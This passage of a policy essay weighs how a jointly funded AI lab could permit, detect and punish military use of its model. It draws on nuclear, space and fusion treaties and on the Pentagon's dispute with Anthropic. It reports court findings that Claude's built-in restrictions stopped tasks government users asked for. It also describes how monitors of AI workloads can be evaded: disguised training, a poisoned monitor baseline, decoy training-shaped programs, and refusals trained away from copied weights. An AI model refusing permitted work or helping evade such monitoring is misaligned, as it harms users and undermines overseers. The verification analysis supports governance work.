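The common rules concern security. Each participating state must set up an authority that manages its users and is responsible for their receivers. Manufacturers of receivers need authorisation, exports are tightly restricted, and the Union can audit the national authorities. A country outside the Union needs an agreement with it before it can take part. Under a 2021 decision, if the operation or use of the system threatens the security of the Union or a member state, the member states can order a response by unanimous decision in the Council.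 If there is no time for the Council to decide, the Union's foreign policy chief can act provisionally.

A joint lab could copy most of this for hosted access. National authorities would issue the accounts, the lab would set the standards for keys and buildings, and the council would keep an emergency power of suspension. A minister in a neutral state could defend the arrangement as a utility that each government uses on its own responsibility. Austria and Ireland already help pay for Galileo through the Union's budget, and EU law still describes it as a civil system under civil control.

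The comparison with Galileo understates how involved the lab would be in military use. A Galileo satellite broadcasts the same signal whether or not soldiers use it, and the signal only lets a receiver work out its position and the time. A hosted model produces a new answer to each request, and that answer may be a list of targets. The lab's computers would then help plan the operation, while Galileo's operators take no part in what users do with their positions.

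A member state can lose this discretion when it leaves the European Union. Britain had put about £1.2 billion into Galileo, but it lost its place in the secure part of the programme as it left the Union. In 2018 the British government announced that its armed forces would not rely on the system.

### Declared military use of nuclear material

Nuclear law gives states some discretion over military use but requires them to declare what they are doing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons but allows some other military uses of nuclear material, such as submarine reactors. These reactors create a problem for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors count each country's uranium and plutonium to check that none of it goes into bombs, and they cannot easily count the fuel inside a submarine on patrol.

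Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model for its inspection agreements, lets a state take nuclear material out of inspection for a military activity that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. The state must inform the agency and make clear that it will not use the material for weapons and that the use does not break any promise to keep the material in peaceful use. The state and the agency then agree on the period or circumstances in which inspection will stop. The state tells the agency the total amount and composition of the uninspected material, and inspection resumes when the material returns to civilian work. The agency's consent covers only matters such as timing and reporting. The agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

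No country had used the procedure when Australia, Britain and the United States announced in September 2021 that Australia would acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Australia plans to buy at least three American boats from the early 2030s and then to build its own with Britain. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. It would receive the reactors as sealed, welded units containing highly enriched uranium fuel meant to last the life of the ship, so the uninspected period could run for about three decades.

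China objects that the plan would put weapons-grade material in the hands of a state without nuclear weapons, and wants all the IAEA's members to have a say. Australia treats the arrangement as a matter between itself and the agency. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said he will send the finished arrangement to its 35-member Board of Governors for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board can refuse it. As in the dispute over the space station, the procedure gives other states no say over the purpose, and the disagreement is about whether they have a say over the terms.

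A joint lab could adapt the procedure. A member would declare that it was taking a named version of the model for military use and report how many copies it held and where. It would also promise not to use the model for a short list of forbidden tasks, such as helping to design biological weapons or launching nuclear weapons. The council would settle the security terms but could not vote on the use. This would give the neutral members more than the space station's rule does, since they would know that a military version existed and would have set minimum limits on its use.

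Some of the procedure for uranium does not carry over to AI models, because a model can be copied. Uranium moved from a power station to a submarine leaves the power station, and uranium that is returned leaves the submarine. A model can be in civilian and military use at the same time, and a ministry that returns its copy may have kept another.

The condition about earlier promises would also work differently for an AI model than for uranium. Australia exports its uranium on terms that exclude military use, and a buyer can keep that uranium separate from other material, at least in its accounts. Suppose a neutral member gave its hospital records to the joint lab for civilian use only. Because the lab would train a single set of weights on those records and all its other data, that member's condition would bar every government from declaring that version of the model for military use, in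 effect restoring a single member's veto.

### The arguments over discretion

Letting each member state decide on its own military use avoids the delay and disclosure of a vote, both in peacetime and in emergencies. The space station's partners submit their plans for using it five years ahead because crew time and power are scarce, but a hosted model can serve a new request within seconds. The Pentagon's behaviour in 1986 suggests that a strong state will insist on something like this rule even for a facility it barely intends to use.

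The rule can make it easier for military powers to join. Russia joined the space station on the same terms as the United States, and neither had to accept the other's definition of "peaceful". The rule's effect on neutral states is less clear. Austria, Sweden and Switzerland all dropped out before the 1988 signing, ostensibly over money. The rule was the same in 1998, when Sweden and Switzerland signed and Austria did not.

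A neutral member's main objection would be that it could become complicit in another member's military use. Under Article 16 of the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state that aids another's unlawful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. A government that voted to approve a targeting system would therefore be more exposed than one that had paid for a general-purpose model years earlier and heard nothing since. Leaving military use to each member may protect the others legally because nobody tells them about it, though being kept uninformed also troubles them politically. The lab itself would have less protection under hosted access, because the Commission has proposed a parallel rule for international organisations and the lab's own machines would be supplying the help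 month after month.

Few voters would accept that defence. A parliament that had approved money for science and health could learn from a newspaper that the model had picked targets in another country's war. Canada's bargain offers a partial remedy. A member that found a use intolerable could leave and receive compensation for its contribution, but it could not remove that contribution from the model's weights.

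Leaving the decision to each member also benefits those with large defence budgets most. Ireland spends between one and two billion euros a year on defence and France more than fifty billion, so if they paid equal shares of the training cost, France would get far more value from the right to military use. Irish hospitals would lose nothing if the French army ran its own copy. If the lab hosted the model instead, it could charge military users more and spend the money on the next training run. Some neutral governments would find that worse, since their civilian model would then depend on military income. A surcharge also wouldn't help if two members were rivals. If Greece and Turkey were both members, for example, the treaty would allow each to use the shared model against the other.

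Hosted access would damage the lab's civilian standing most, because its engineers would keep the service running for defence ministries and its data centres could become military targets. If the lab instead gave out copies or locked installations, its own work could remain civilian, and it could recruit scientists and foreign partners on that basis, as CERN does. But this is unlikely to reassure members who worry about military use, since their concern is what other governments will do with the weights.

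## Detecting and answering a breach

Suppose one of the ten founders breaks the rule they agreed on. Its health ministry received the shared model to read hospital scans, and its army now uses it to choose targets. The other nine governments have to find out before they can respond, and their chances of finding out depend mostly on where the weights are.

### What the lab sees under hosted access

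Under hosted access, the lab can record every request and answer, along with the account, the time and any attached files. If a health ministry's account began sending map coordinates and radio transcripts, the lab would have strong evidence of military use. The lab would also have reason to investigate an account that sent a million systematic questions, because somebody might be training a smaller model on the answers.

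Companies already scan this kind of traffic automatically. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon describes safeguards on the commercial version of the company's Claude model. They work in real time, detecting activity that Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervening.

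Scanning requests one at a time produces many false alarms, because nearly all requests are innocent. Suppose the lab handles a million requests a day, of which 200 are disguised military ones, and its scanner catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 180 military requests and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be real.

Counting alarms per account works better. A clerk who sends 20 innocent requests a day would trigger a false alarm about once in five days, while an officer who sends 20 military requests a day would trigger about 18 alarms a day. But if the army spread its 200 daily requests over 200 civilian accounts, each would trigger about one alarm on any given day, and so would thousands of innocent accounts. The lab also can't see whether a civilian official passes an answer on to the navy.

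An automatic safeguard can also hinder legitimate work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control, and Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the arrangement. A joint lab's hospitals and laboratories would run into the same problem.

A defence ministry that is allowed some uses of the model would want its requests encrypted, with no record that the lab's staff could read. One compromise is to run the scanner in a sealed part of the chip that executes only code both sides have approved, and to report only the number of alarms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss this kind of sealed computing for testing models, but warn that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced governments.

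Somebody would still have to read the flagged requests. ITER offers a partial model. Every two years its Council appoints an independent assessor, who has full access to the organisation's staff, books and records and must protect confidential information. ITER's assessor examines only management, but a joint lab could have a security-cleared assessor read flagged requests and report to its council whether a breach had occurred, without repeating what the requests contained.

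### What it sees when a member holds a copy

Once a member runs its own copy, the lab knows only what the member reports, such as which version it holds, how many copies exist, where they run and what they are used for. Researchers have done much work on checking such reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into confirming that declared work is what the operator says it is and confirming that no undeclared work is going on, in known or hidden data centres.

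Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to detect a breach. Three use equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Much of the equipment either does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined cheat.

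Power sensors have advanced the most in recent months. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a chip for training and running large models. From five-second recordings, their classifier distinguished training, ordinary use of a trained model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training is recognisable because the chip's power dips briefly each time the program updates the model's weights.

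Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a detector trained on the others. The detector caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. It caught the fourth, which hides small updates among ordinary requests, only 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but adding a check for the power dip raised that to at least 98 per cent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector first records the chip's supply current while it does its declared work, and the monitor then flags anything that looks different. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained hidden training, and caught all 188 hidden episodes on the test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

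One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but at that rate a site with a probe on each of 1,000 chips would have about 2,700 false alarms a day. Kimpson also used a single chip and a small model.

The method depends on the first recordings being free of hidden training. Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about a minute and a half, to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

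None of these measurements shows what the computing is for. Scher and Thiergart point out that a chip's signals look much alike whether the model is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes decoy programs that reproduce the rhythm of training without training anything, so even a detection of training shows only that "a training-shaped schedule is running".

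The sensors could still help enforce a narrower rule. The founders might let members run their copies freely but require them to report any further training. An unexplained training signal would then be a breach, even if nobody knew what the member was training the model to do.

Small operations are likely to escape this kind of monitoring. Baker and colleagues study only activities that use thousands of chips for months, and a ministry needs far fewer to run one copy of the model or train it further on satellite photographs. They expect sensors to miss such small deployments, and whistleblowing to work badly because so few people need to know about them.

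Baker and colleagues list limits on military models, perhaps restrictions on using weapons data in training, among the rules governments might check. But an inspector would have to examine the ministry's training data, which would show which weapons it was working on and against whom, and few ministries would agree to that. Baker and colleagues also concede that a small model is often enough for a narrow military task.

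### Llama and China's army

Outsiders have sometimes learned of military use because the users published it. In June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They had built it on an early Llama model, whose weights Meta had released to the public. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024) brought the paper to wide attention that November.

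Meta called the army's use of its model unauthorised under the licence but had few ways to stop it, since anyone could download the model. The researchers used only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called a drop in the ocean. Her remark was meant to cast doubt on ChatBIT's abilities. Reuters could not confirm those abilities or establish whether the army had put the tool into service. But a project this small is also easy to hide, and Meta would probably never have known about it if the researchers had not published.

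A joint lab would be in a somewhat better position than Meta, because it would know which ten governments held copies. It could also require small differences in each copy's weights, so that it could trace a stolen or resold copy to its source. These differences would not show how the copy was used.

### A copy on a secret network

If the copy runs on a network with no outside connection, the lab cannot see how it is used. The Pentagon's use of Claude is the best-documented example of how this affects a supplier.

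During the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven used Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. On the same day, a missile hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 120 children. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and several news organisations concluded that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk.

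In a Bloomberg interview published that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He also said he thought the company's principle had been obeyed, because a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. Investigators can identify a missile from its remains, but they cannot tell from those remains which program suggested the target.

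The California court's order explains why Anthropic knew so little. The Pentagon ran a version called Claude Gov, which gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores or the requests. It could not alter the model or shut it down after delivery, and its ban on certain uses was only contractual. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it had no control, because the government had called such control a danger. But the government did not dispute these facts and largely dropped its claim that the company had secret access.

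Asking questions can also harm the party that asks. Fortune (2026) reported that a Palantir executive interpreted contact from Anthropic as disapproval of Claude's use in a military raid and passed the details to the Pentagon. Anthropic said it had discussed only routine technical matters with its partners. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, later cited the supposed questioning as one reason to treat the company as a risk.

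A defence ministry with a copy on a secret network would expect the same terms from a joint lab, with no lab staff on site and no reports sent back. The lab would know only which version it had delivered and when. Any other information would have to come from leaks, court cases, parliamentary inquiries or another member's spies, and a government might be unwilling to show the council evidence from its own spies.

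### The CIRUS reactor

Nuclear suppliers once relied on promises of peaceful use without inspections. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later known as CIRUS, as foreign aid, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use the reactor and whatever it produced only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not yet exist to verify this.

CIRUS started up in 1960 and, like other reactors of its kind, turned some of its uranium fuel into plutonium. Indian scientists extracted the plutonium, and on 18 May 1974 they set off a nuclear device under the desert in Rajasthan, in what the government called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

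The claim had some basis at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosions for digging and mining, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed, has an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful ones. Canada had written to India in 1971 that it would reconsider their cooperation if India carried out a nuclear explosion. Indira Gandhi's government declined to say how the agreement applied to what it called a hypothetical case. Each government could therefore say that it had kept to its own reading of "peaceful".

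Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days of India's 1974 nuclear test and ended it in 1976 after talks failed. This slowed India's nuclear power programme, but Canada could not take back what it had already supplied. India kept the plutonium, the expertise and the CIRUS reactor, which it ran until 2010.

Suppliers then required buyers to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose, which removed the argument over the meaning of "peaceful". Buyers also had to accept IAEA inspection of what they bought. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the main exporting countries formed in response to the Indian test, published guidelines with both conditions in 1978.

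Inspection made it much less necessary to judge a state's intentions. Inspectors weigh nuclear material, seal containers and check camera recordings, and if eight kilograms of plutonium are missing, they don't need to know what the state wanted it for. The system still failed in Iraq, where inspectors were checking declared material while the government ran a secret weapons programme that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many states later accepted wider inspections that could look for undeclared work, which is the second half of the task Baker and colleagues describe.

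A joint lab could adopt part of this by setting binding rules on things that can be counted. If members had to declare their copies of the model, as under the procedure adapted from submarine fuel, an undeclared copy would be a breach whatever the member did with it, and the council would not have to decide whether a particular air strike was peaceful. Baker and colleagues note that states can also treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation in itself.

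A peaceful-purposes clause for an AI model could not be modeled on the ban on nuclear explosions. A nuclear explosion is recognizable, but nothing observable marks a language model's answer as military. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty for a different purpose that avoids this difficulty. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Inspectors can check such limits because very large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. But a copy of a model's weights fits on a portable drive, so an inspector could easily count declared copies but would have little hope of finding an undeclared one.

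### Disputes under ITER's rules

If a member denies a breach, the partners need a way to settle the dispute. Under Article 25 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, the parties must first consult. Either side can then ask the chair of the Council to mediate, or a delegate from an uninvolved member if the chair's country is part of the dispute. The mediation meeting must start within 30 days of the request and end within another 60. The mediator then writes a report with a recommendation.

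A joint lab with these rules could take three months to reach a recommendation, which the accused government would be free to ignore. A military campaign can move faster than that, as when American forces reportedly struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 37 days. The founders would therefore need an interim rule, for example that the lab stops delivering new versions to the accused ministry until the mediator reports. They could also make arbitration compulsory, as ESA's convention does, instead of requiring both sides' consent, as ITER's does.

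Arbitrators would need evidence, which is hard to get from a secret network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI computers. A ministry could keep the data under seal and show it only to arbitrators, who could use the fingerprints to check that nobody had altered it. They would then have to judge from the content whether the use was peaceful, but only in the few cases that reached them.

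Under Article 26 of the ITER Agreement, any party except Euratom, the host, may give notice of withdrawal once the treaty has been in force for ten years. The notice takes effect at the end of the following financial year. A party that leaves still owes its contribution to the construction cost and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of the cost of dismantling it. Its existing obligations also continue, presumably including the duty to use ITER's technology peacefully.

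Even if a joint lab's peaceful-purposes rule also continued to bind members after they withdrew, a former member would no longer sit on the council. Mediation under ITER's rules would end with a recommendation, which a former member would have even less reason to accept than a current one. The founders could require each member to consent in advance to arbitration over anything it takes with it when it leaves.

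### Suspension, votes and money

ITER's treaty sets no penalty for breaking the peaceful-use article, such as suspension, expulsion or loss of votes. Under the IAEA's stricter statute, the agency's Board can cut off assistance to a state that breaks its safeguards obligations and ask for the return of materials and equipment, and the agency can suspend the state's membership rights.

Asking for a copy of a model back achieves little, and the other penalties work differently depending on who holds the weights.

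| Penalty | If the lab hosts the model | If the member has a copy | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspending access | Takes effect at once | Stops only new versions | May also cut off hospitals |
| Removing votes | The member can still use the model | The member can still use the model | The other members must agree to it |
| Repayment | The lab can close the account until the member pays | The member can refuse to pay | Small compared with a large defence budget |

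Suspension is the strongest penalty under hosted access, but it can punish people who had nothing to do with the breach. The lab could limit the harm by giving each ministry its own account and closing only the accounts used in the breach. If the army had borrowed the health ministry's account, though, closing it would interrupt work in hospitals unless the lab gave them new accounts under closer supervision.

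**Removing votes** does not affect the civilian service. It matters most when requests need unanimous approval, because a member that ignores the rule could otherwise still block other countries' requests. But the other members may be unwilling to act. The European Union can suspend a government's votes over a serious breach of the Union's values, but every other member must first agree that the breach exists, and for years Hungary and Poland each promised to protect the other. A joint lab could instead require two-thirds of the members other than the accused. In a lab of ten, that means six of the other nine, so four allies could still prevent it.

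**Repayment** would compensate members who objected to paying for the military use. If ten members shared a $1.1 billion training run equally, each share would be $110 million. Making France pay its share a second time would cost it about 0.2 per cent of its annual defence budget. The same fine would take up much more of a small state's budget, so the founders might set it as a percentage of defence spending.

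Scher and colleagues would back their treaty with economic sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt forbidden projects if necessary. These measures suit a treaty meant to prevent human extinction better than a dispute among partners over a logistics program. They would also be hard to use between members of the European Union, which share a single market and can't simply stop trading with one another.

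### Whether a defence ministry could rely on the lab

The ability to suspend access makes the rule enforceable but also makes the model less useful for defence. An army that plans its deliveries with the shared model could lose it in the middle of a war, perhaps by the vote of governments that oppose the war. The Pentagon made this argument against Anthropic, telling the court that it could not rely on a company that might cut off access at any time, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

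Anthropic replied that it could not shut Claude off, and the California court accepted this. But the supplier also designs the next version, and the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic in September found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a Claude designed not to perform some national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users had asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A defence ministry would therefore still worry about a joint lab that gave up its off switch but kept the power to train refusals into later versions.

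The founders could promise members notice before suspending their access. When the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic in February 2026, the company offered to keep its models available for as long as the Pentagon needed to change suppliers. The Pentagon's order gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products, which suggests roughly how long a large ministry thinks it needs. But with that much notice, a member could go on breaking the rule for six months. The founders could suspend access immediately for a short list of uses, such as targeting without approval, and give notice for everything else.

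Another possibility is to let a member keep the version it has and withhold only later ones. No army would lose a working system overnight, and the penalty would grow as the old version fell behind. This works well against a member that needs the lab's models and poorly against one with a strong AI industry of its own.

The lab could also require several parties to approve the decision, as Baker and colleagues recommend for any enforcement action when the monitoring equipment can also block use of the chips. An army could then be confident that no single rival would cut it off, though a coalition of rivals still might.

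Scher and Thiergart suggest designing models to refuse requests that would violate international agreements, which would need no switch. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research. A member with a copy of the weights could train the refusal away, so this approach would work only under hosted access or in a locked installation. A ministry would probably also see it as another form of the control it had objected to.

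The remaining reply is to accept that armies won't fully rely on the shared model. A ministry that knows the lab can suspend its access would keep a second supplier, and would use the shared model for work that could continue without it, such as translation and routine planning. That would disappoint a government that joined to stop depending on American or Chinese suppliers, but it would suit a neutral member quite well, because armies would least want to risk losing the model in the uses that member objects to most, such as choosing targets.
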